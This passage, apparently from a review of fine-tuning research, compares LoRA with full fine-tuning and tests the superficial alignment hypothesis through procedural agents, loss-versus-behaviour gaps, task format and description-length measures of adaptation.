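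Gupta and colleagues also produced the habit of giving in to hints without training. They took the average difference between Tulu-3's activations and the base model's at one layer, and added it to the base model. The base model then gave in to 87% of hints, compared with 78% for Tulu-3. But without a hint it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Tulu-3, so adding the difference reproduced the habit without most of the improvement in answering questions.

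## Multi-step procedures and the format of the task

An assistant that books trips or handles insurance claims has to follow a procedure over many turns, and the right next step depends on what the customer has already said. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models on such procedures and concluded, in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, that low-rank updates can't capture this kind of knowledge. Their LoRA models predicted held-out conversations slightly better than their fully fine-tuned models but carried out the procedures much worse. The gap in behavior is large, but the way they trained the models allows other explanations.

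### Training a model to follow a flowchart

The researchers wrote each procedure as a flowchart. The one for travel booking has 14 nodes. The agent gathers preferences, checks whether it has enough information, presents options and confirms the booking, looping back when something is missing. The flowchart for supporting users of the video-call program Zoom also has 14 nodes, and the one for insurance claims has 55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote training conversations that followed paths through each flowchart. The conversations never mentioned the flowchart, so the model being trained had to learn the procedure from examples.

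Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which was already a chat model, was trained on 1,912 travel conversations. Qwen3-8B was trained on 6,264 Zoom conversations and, separately, on 2,700 insurance conversations. The adapters covered every linear layer in the transformer blocks. The learning rate was 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

Claude then played 200 customers for each tuned model and scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For task success, as Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, a companion paper, a 5 means that the agent completed the procedure and reached a clear end, and a 3 that the conversation fizzled out after the middle stages. GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations as a check. These are the averages for task success:

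| Procedure and judge | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, Claude | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel, GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom, Claude | – | 3.99 | – | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom, GPT-4.1 | – | 4.34 | – | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance, Claude | – | 1.90 | – | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance, GPT-4.1 | – | 3.15 | – | 3.33 | 4.17 |

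Both judges scored full fine-tuning higher on all five qualities in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. At rank 32, the average lead across the five qualities was 1.94 points for travel, 0.90 for Zoom and 2.17 for insurance according to Claude, but 0.84, 0.22 and 0.85 according to GPT-4.1. Dennis and colleagues suggest that Claude marks down contradictory or invented content, while GPT-4.1 mostly checks whether the agent went through the stages.

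The LoRA models brought 95.5 to 99% of the travel conversations to an end. The researchers infer that the models followed the wrong steps to get there, for example by skipping a decision or failing to ask for something they needed.

### Lower loss, worse behavior

The researchers also measured loss per token on 50 held-out travel conversations:

| | Full fine-tuning, last four turns | Full fine-tuning, all turns | LoRA rank 32, last four turns | LoRA rank 32, all turns |
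|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.01 | 2.22 | 2.01 | 2.22 |
| After 3 passes | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| After 6 passes | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

LoRA's lowest average loss was below that of full fine-tuning (0.81 compared with 0.89), but its task success was also lower (2.54 compared with 4.11). Even models with equal loss can behave differently after instruction tuning.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A customer has already given dates and a budget, so the agent should present some options. A model that has lost its place asks, "When would you like to travel?" This is a perfectly normal thing for a travel agent to say, just at the wrong time. Suppose that each turn has 40 tokens and that one of them settles which step the agent takes:

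| | Probability of the right step | Average loss on the other 39 tokens | Average loss on all 40 | Chance of six right steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Second model | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2% |

The second model's slightly better wording lowers its loss more than its poor choice of step raises it. Its mistakes also don't build up when researchers measure loss, because the model predicts each token from the correct conversation up to that point. With a real customer, it would have to continue from its own mistakes.

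Dennis and colleagues give a real case of an agent losing its place in a procedure, though the agent was not a LoRA model. Software told an untuned 3-billion-weight model which step to take at each turn. A customer who wanted to spend six days in Japan with a friend said the dates were flexible. The agent's questions were fluent, but it asked about dates or preferences three times before it offered any options. The fully fine-tuned model handled the same customer efficiently and got a 5 for task success, but it placed Kyoto's Gion Festival in late May or early June, although the festival is in July. A high score for following the procedure therefore doesn't mean the advice was correct.

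### Other explanations for the low scores

Dennis and colleagues believe that LoRA learned local wording without learning to keep track of the conversation. They cite the loss on the last four turns, where LoRA's rose from 0.92 to 0.97 between the third and sixth passes, while full fine-tuning's fell steadily from 2.01 to 1.00. But LoRA's loss also started at 2.01, and it ended 0.03 below full fine-tuning's, a difference that could be noise with only 50 conversations. The rise is a sign of overfitting and doesn't show that LoRA followed the conversation less well than full fine-tuning. The claim therefore depends on the behavior scores.

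The loss and the behavior scores may not come from the same adapter. For full fine-tuning, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, from the fourth pass. For LoRA, they report 20 passes and don't mention selecting a checkpoint, although its loss was lowest after the third pass. If they scored the final adapter, its loss may well have been higher than full fine-tuning's.

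The travel adapters' other scores don't fit the explanation well. A model that had learned the wording but not the procedure should at least sound like a travel agent, but the rank-32 adapter scored only 2.29 for naturalness and 2.27 for using the customer's information accurately. In the companion paper, the same 3-billion-weight model scored 3.96 and 4.69 without any tuning, when software chose its steps. The software may explain part of this difference, since a muddled procedure can make a conversation seem unnatural. But LoRA training probably also damaged the model's general ability to hold a conversation.

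The researchers did not tune the learning rate for either method. They followed the usual rule of thumb and set the LoRA rate to ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. They argue that another rate would not have helped, because LoRA had already converged and begun to overfit. But overfitting after three passes seems more like a reason to try a lower rate or stop earlier.

The fixed learning rate might explain why higher ranks did worse on travel. The researchers set α to twice the rank, so the factor α/r that multiplies the adapter's output was always 2. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, the best learning rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so it should halve between rank 32 and rank 128. This can't fully explain the result, because rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32 on Zoom and insurance at the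 same learning rate.

Dennis and colleagues offer an argument from the weights that, if correct, would make the learning rate irrelevant. They took the update that full fine-tuning had made to each matrix and calculated how much of it the best possible rank-128 approximation would keep:

share kept = (σ₁² + … + σ₁₂₈²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the update's singular values, from largest to smallest. The average share was 42.5% for travel, 50.8% for Zoom and 43.0% for insurance. They conclude that no rank-128 adapter could do the job, however well trained. That would follow if the procedure required this particular update, but a different, low-rank update might produce the same behavior. Biderman and colleagues also found high-rank updates when they fully fine-tuned a model on code instructions, but a rank-256 adapter matched that model's score. A direct test would be to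 reduce the full fine-tuning update to rank 128 and have the resulting model talk to the same 200 customers.

### When loss predicts behavior

Earlier studies had also found that a model's loss can be a poor guide to the quality of its answers. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model's answers improved even as it got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, so they chose the final checkpoint by hand. *EvoLM* (2025) reports almost no correlation between how well post-trained models predicted validation text and their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

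In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the AI company Baseten, trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four customers' tasks at a range of learning rates. When they held the model, dataset and training method fixed, runs with lower loss generally got better ratings from a model judge. This relationship did not hold across model families or over repeated passes through the data. Loss was lowest by about the second pass and then rose until the eighth, while task ratings held steady or improved.

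Their comparison of training methods had the opposite result from the procedural study. After one pass, full fine-tuning had the lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its improvement in loss. When they trained models with both methods for the same number of passes, LoRA's task ratings were as good or better.

These results make it unlikely that LoRA fails at customer-service work in general. They are also evidence that overtraining does not fully explain the low travel scores. Eight passes over the training data did not lower task ratings, although they often made the models worse at following other instructions. But the judge rated only one reply per conversation, and the model wrote that reply after a correct history, so a model that tends to lose its place over several turns could still do well.

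### Changing the format of the answer

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison on a much simpler task, deciding whether a user's prompt is safe or unsafe. They trained two models with 400 million weights on 29,095 labeled prompts, using either rank-16 adapters or full fine-tuning, with 15 random seeds in most cases. One was a decoder, which predicts the next token like the other language models discussed here. The other was an encoder, which reads a text in both directions and can't write a free-form answer.

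The decoder answered in one of three formats. In the first, a classification head, which is a small new layer, converted the model's internal state into a score for each of the two labels. In the second, the model wrote "safe" or "unsafe" using its existing output layer, which LoRA leaves frozen. In the third, it wrote the same verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can improve the verdict only through training.

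The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones:

| Model and format | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.75 points |
| Decoder, generated verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.65 points |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.08 points |
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.06 points |
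| Encoder, classification head, tuned learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 points |

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was almost the same whether the decoder answered in a word or through a classification head. Adding a reason to the answer closed the gap, because it raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3. Alderete and colleagues had expected LoRA to fall further behind as the format became more demanding.

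To find out what made the reason useful, they replaced it with other sentences and retrained the LoRA decoder. One fixed sentence of about the same length gave 78.2%, slightly worse than the verdict alone. Reasons written for other prompts gave 80.3%, or 81.1% if those prompts had the same label. Extra length alone is therefore not enough, and part of the benefit comes from the reason fitting the prompt. Nobody has yet explained why including a reason helps LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

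The learning rate may also explain some of the format effect. The original rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. For the encoder, the researchers then searched six rates per method on separate data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates, and full fine-tuning's lead disappeared. The researchers did not repeat this search for the decoder, but halving LoRA's rate there raised its score with a generated verdict from 78.7% to 80.4%, which reduces the apparent benefit of adding a reason from 4.0 points to 2.3.

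The original rates are the same as those in the procedural study, but this doesn't establish that LoRA's rate was too high there too, because the two studies scaled the adapter's output differently. Alderete and colleagues multiplied it by 16 in the classification study, while Dennis and colleagues multiplied it by 2 in the procedural study. At the same rank and nominal learning rate, the first steps in the classification study would be about eight times as large. *Learning Rate Matters* cites theoretical work suggesting that tuning this multiplier is equivalent to tuning the learning rate. The classification study shows that untuned rates can create a gap of about two percentage points in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether better rates would close the much larger gap in the procedural study.

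### Evidence on style

Before training, both models did no better than guessing on the classification task, and LoRA raised their accuracy by about 30 points. Since a one-word answer leaves hardly any room for style, this is fairly good evidence that adapters learn more than style. Pretraining may already have taught the models to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, in which case the adapter only had to connect that difference to a label. This would be consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but not with the claim that LoRA learns only how to begin a response.

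The models still judged harmfulness fairly crudely. When the LoRA decoder gave only a verdict, it flagged 66.0% of a set of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Training it to add a reason cut this to 29.1%. The fully fine-tuned decoder flagged 45.7% when it gave only a verdict and 34.2% when it also gave a reason.

The procedural study is harder to interpret because the researchers did not test the untuned models on the same conversations without help from software. The Zoom adapters followed the procedure fairly well, and Claude rated their task success at about 4 out of 5, but we don't know how much of that ability they learned in training. The travel adapters did badly on naturalness as well as procedure, so they are poor examples of a model that learned only style.

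*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) reports results closer to the style-only view from training Qwen3-8B to play fictional characters. With LoRA, the model easily learned how to mark actions and address other characters but absorbed little of the characters' background. Raising the learning rate helped it learn more of the background but caused overfitting, so the developers switched to full fine-tuning. They attribute the problem to the low rank, but Kaplan and colleagues' adapters learned thousands of facts from short questions and answers, so the way the role-playing data presented the background may have mattered more.

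## How much information instruction following requires

A base model needs very little extra information to start following instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on answers without the questions can be enough, and that even three handwritten rules can work. Later work measured the necessary information in bits, which gives the superficial alignment hypothesis a precise form. But an update of only a few bits can still change more than the style of the answers.

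### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the responses in LIMA, the small dataset behind the original hypothesis, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. A model judge compared their answers with those of the same base models trained on the complete instruction-response pairs. A length-corrected win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. Llama-2-7B's win rate was 43.3% after training on responses alone and 2.4% with no tuning. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 43.7% and 4.7%.

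The base models apparently could already match responses to instructions. In a separate test, the untuned Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. The untuned model writes neither response because it gives other text, such as more questions, a higher probability than both.

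About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have indirectly taught the model how instructions and responses are connected. But in a repeat of the experiment with those openings rewritten, OLMo's win rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same with low-rank adapters. They attached rank-64 adapters to all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained them on only the responses from Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA. The response-only models won 39 to 41% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, against models whose adapters were trained on full instruction-response pairs. Human raters called most comparisons a tie, but when they had a preference, they usually chose the model trained on full pairs. For the Alpaca models, they preferred it in 16% of comparisons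 and the response-only model in 4%.

Training on responses alone may harm a model's skills more than training on instruction-response pairs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7% on GSM8K before tuning, 51.0% after training on Alpaca's pairs and 43.6% after training on Alpaca's responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the two scores after tuning differed by less than two points.

### Poems, recipes and three rules

Even the wrong kind of answer can be enough. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on single tasks and compared the results with the LIMA-tuned model on general instructions:

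| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model trained on mathematics also answered most requests normally, although it often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. It wrote entirely in the style of that data only when the request resembled a mathematics problem. But the model trained on chess answered almost everything with a chess game.

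To show how simple a sufficient change can be, the researchers then wrote one by hand. At every position, they gave each token w a score r(w) and adjusted the base model's probabilities:

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × e^r(w)

Three rules set the scores:

- The token that ends the answer gets a score that rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. Symbols from the prompt template and words such as "I" and "should", with which the base model often begins a needless refusal, get between −3 and −6. Line breaks, list and heading marks and the exclamation mark get +1.
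- Any token that the answer already contains gets −1.5.

Suppose the base model gives the ending a probability of 0.1% after 100 tokens, and the other tokens have scores of zero. The ending's score at that point is 6, which multiplies its odds by about 403 and raises its probability to 29%. After 150 tokens, the same calculation gives 89%.

With these rules, the untuned Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model. Removing the ending rule cut this to 10.4%, and removing either of the others also lowered it substantially. The rules contain no facts, so any facts in the answers came from pretraining. But many of the answers were poor. The question about state names, for example, produced a general description of the United States. The results prove only that a simple change can be enough to produce instruction following. In an online summary of *Instruction Following without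 Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt writes that tuned models probably don't learn these particular rules.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score on any task. They fully fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data, and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly according to

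P = aD^(1/b)

where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500, so ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35. In coding, b was 23.43, and ten times as much data raised the score by only about a tenth. The mathematics curve must flatten at some point, since the formula passes 100% at about 280,000 examples.

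Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Most formatting errors disappeared within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining. They conclude that a model doesn't acquire all its capabilities in pretraining, because it can improve its reasoning, "or learn to apply it effectively", during tuning. But learning to apply reasoning effectively is compatible with the hypothesis, and their experiment can't distinguish this from an improvement in the reasoning itself.

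In another comparison, they trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA or 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%. GPT-4o's preference for chatty wrong answers over terse correct ones makes it a poor judge of ability, which is a reason for caution about the win rates that Hewitt and colleagues report.

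To test whether tuning can also add knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote a question about each of 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining. Training on these questions and answers raised accuracy on them from 8% to 65%, or to 81% if the model had first been trained to answer other questions step by step. This shows that full fine-tuning can add facts, though the test repeated the training questions. The step-by-step training alone raised accuracy from 8% to 32% even though it covered none of the events, so some of the improvement must have come from better use of information already in the model, or from better guessing.

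### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) calls a change to a model superficial if an adjustment to the last layer's matrix W can reproduce it, because such an adjustment leaves all the earlier layers as they were. The last layer multiplies an internal vector h by W to produce one score for each possible next token.

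They froze the rest of the base model and trained an addition to W on about 3,000 questions, so that the base model's predictions came as close as possible to those of its official chat version. These are the results on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Model and test | Base model | Changed output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
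| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 33% | 64% | 75% |

With the new output layer, Llama-2 also gave no harmful answers on a safety test, as with the chat versions. But in mathematics it improved only a quarter to three-fifths as much as the chat versions did. Its predictions almost exactly matched the chat version's for the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and matched less closely after that. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial but that reasoning is not.

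In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, the model began "To find the total cost" and worked out all three amounts correctly, but gave their sum as $894. The chat version gave the correct sum, $694.

The unchanged earlier layers process each new word as the model writes it, so a better opening can improve the reasoning that follows. The wrong sum is weaker evidence that the chat version learned something deep, because the base model may have been able to add these numbers in a different context, such as after a few worked examples.

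### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed word "superficial" with a length. They define a task as a collection of possible inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score δ. If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : the score of program P on task T, given θ, is at least δ }

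The formal hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one when the model is available. The definition doesn't set a maximum program length or a minimum score, so the researchers plot the best score they found at each length.

Several familiar ways of adapting a model count as programs:

- **A prompt.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before every test question. The weights stay the same.
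- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples. When it runs, it decompresses them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **An adapter.** The program contains the finished adapter's weights, usually at 16 bits each, and attaches them to the model. The data used to train the adapter doesn't count.

The model's predictions help compress prompts and training data. Each token's compressed size equals its training loss in bits, which is one bit if the model gives the token a probability of 50% and about ten bits if it gives 0.1%. The full mathematics training set of 395,000 examples compressed to about 30 million bits, or 76 per example.

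Each measured length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score, because no general procedure can find the shortest one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining selected training data with a few trained weights, but did not succeed.

The lengths also depend on what the researchers count, which is the Python script but not the software libraries it uses. Switching to another programming language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could matter a lot for one of a few thousand bits.

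### How short the programs were

Without adaptation, the three tested models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this program used a prompt, as the shortest programs generally did, its script took up 3,704 bits, leaving 654 for the compressed prompt. With about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes), or about 275 times as much information, the same model scored 78.4%, about six points more.

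In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.63 to 34.43. The best IFEval scores required slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), although a later comparison in the paper gives 25 million for Olmo3-7B.

Prompts gave the shortest programs, subsets of the training data gave longer ones, and adapters gave the longest, which also scored highest. Even a small adapter is long by this measure. According to Morris and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3-8B has at least 3 million trainable numbers, which take up 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes, at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore also used a version of LoRA that learns how many bits to use for each number.

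An adapter can learn far less information than its file has room for. Tan and colleagues found that adapters memorized only about 2 bits per trainable number, though each number takes 16 bits to store. Morris and colleagues reached 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. But their model was already instruction-tuned, and the paper gives its starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain was somewhere between 3 and 15 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

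Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after their developers' own post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. With SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, their best GSM8K score was 58.4% starting from the pretrained version and 82.8% starting from the post-trained one. The pretrained version needed a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved the post-trained models. The researchers interpret this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, so the developers had already done much of the adaptation.

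The figure of 50 billion bits is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights, which suggests that the program stored the whole retrained model. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program could produce the same model by storing the compressed training set, about 30 million bits, and repeating the training. That program would be less than a thousandth as long. The same argument applies to any adapter that takes up more space than its training data.

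### Replies to the two challenges

In response to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that reaching a higher score on a task can require more information. Continued improvement with more data is therefore not an objection, as long as the total information required stays small.

A rough calculation supports this reply. Even at 1,000 bits per example, well above the average of 76 in the larger training set, the 7,500 GSM8K training examples that Raghavendra and colleagues used would fit in less than a megabyte. Llama-3-8B's steady improvement in mathematics therefore required very little information compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

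But the claim in the reply is weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a small set of examples should be enough for tuning, and the rising mathematics scores count against that. The formal version sets no limit on program length, so it is hard to see what result would refute it. Few people doubt that a pretrained model makes mathematics or translation easier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't estimate how long the programs would need to be without a pretrained model, so they haven't measured how much pretraining shortens them.

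They reply to Chen and colleagues that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. In their tests on Olmo3-7B, this produced longer programs and lower scores than their other methods. They also see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a change to the last layer can bring out.

They are clearly right about size. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an internal width of 4,096, so its output layer contains about 131 million weights, which take up 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. The supposedly superficial change can therefore take over 40 times as much space as a rank-1 adapter that modifies every layer.

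However, Chen and colleagues asked which parts of the computation must change, and program length doesn't measure that. A prompt adds very few bits and leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the activations in every layer. Its effect is therefore superficial when judged by program length, but not when judged by which parts of the computation change.

In practice, a prompt can also do worse than the new output layer. With the URIAL prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 4.9% on GSM8K, compared with 14.0% with the new output layer. Llama-2-13B scored 17.7% with the prompt and 22.6% with the new layer. The strong results from very short programs came from newer models, one of which was also much larger.

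### What a short program can contain

A short program adds little information to a model, but that information can change the content of the model's answers, not just their style. The instruction "Answer every question falsely" takes between a few dozen and a few hundred bits, and a model that obeyed it would change the content of every answer. Closely imitating one novelist's prose could take megabytes without adding any facts about the world.

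A program of 10 million bits could also hold many new facts. The 8,000 facts that Kaplan and colleagues taught their models amount to roughly 80,000 bits, less than a hundredth of the program's size. So the finding that an adapter fits within a megabyte or two doesn't support the claim that LoRA learns only how to begin a response and what style to use.

IFEval, the test for instruction following, is particularly unsuitable for settling this. It checks whether a text obeys rules that a computer can verify, such as using only lowercase letters or no commas, so an answer can pass even if every statement in it is false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took a version of Olmo3-7B that had never been pretrained and trained it on 37,000 answers that had passed checks for the same kinds of rules. It then scored 26.6% on IFEval, although its best GSM8K score was 1.1%. Obeying some of the rules evidently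 requires very little knowledge.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a different measure, meant to help distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. They add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

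EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the weights at that point, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The result estimates how much the model learned that also helps with new questions. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorizing them doesn't help predict other labels.

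Unrelated facts would behave much like random labels. If a model were trained on 1,000 of them, the first 100 answers might take 15 bits each to encode while the model learns the format, and the other 900 might take 10 bits each, for a total of 10,500. After training, new facts of the same kind would still take 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts, so the excess is 500 bits. All of it comes from learning the format, even if further passes over the data have taught the model all 1,000 facts.
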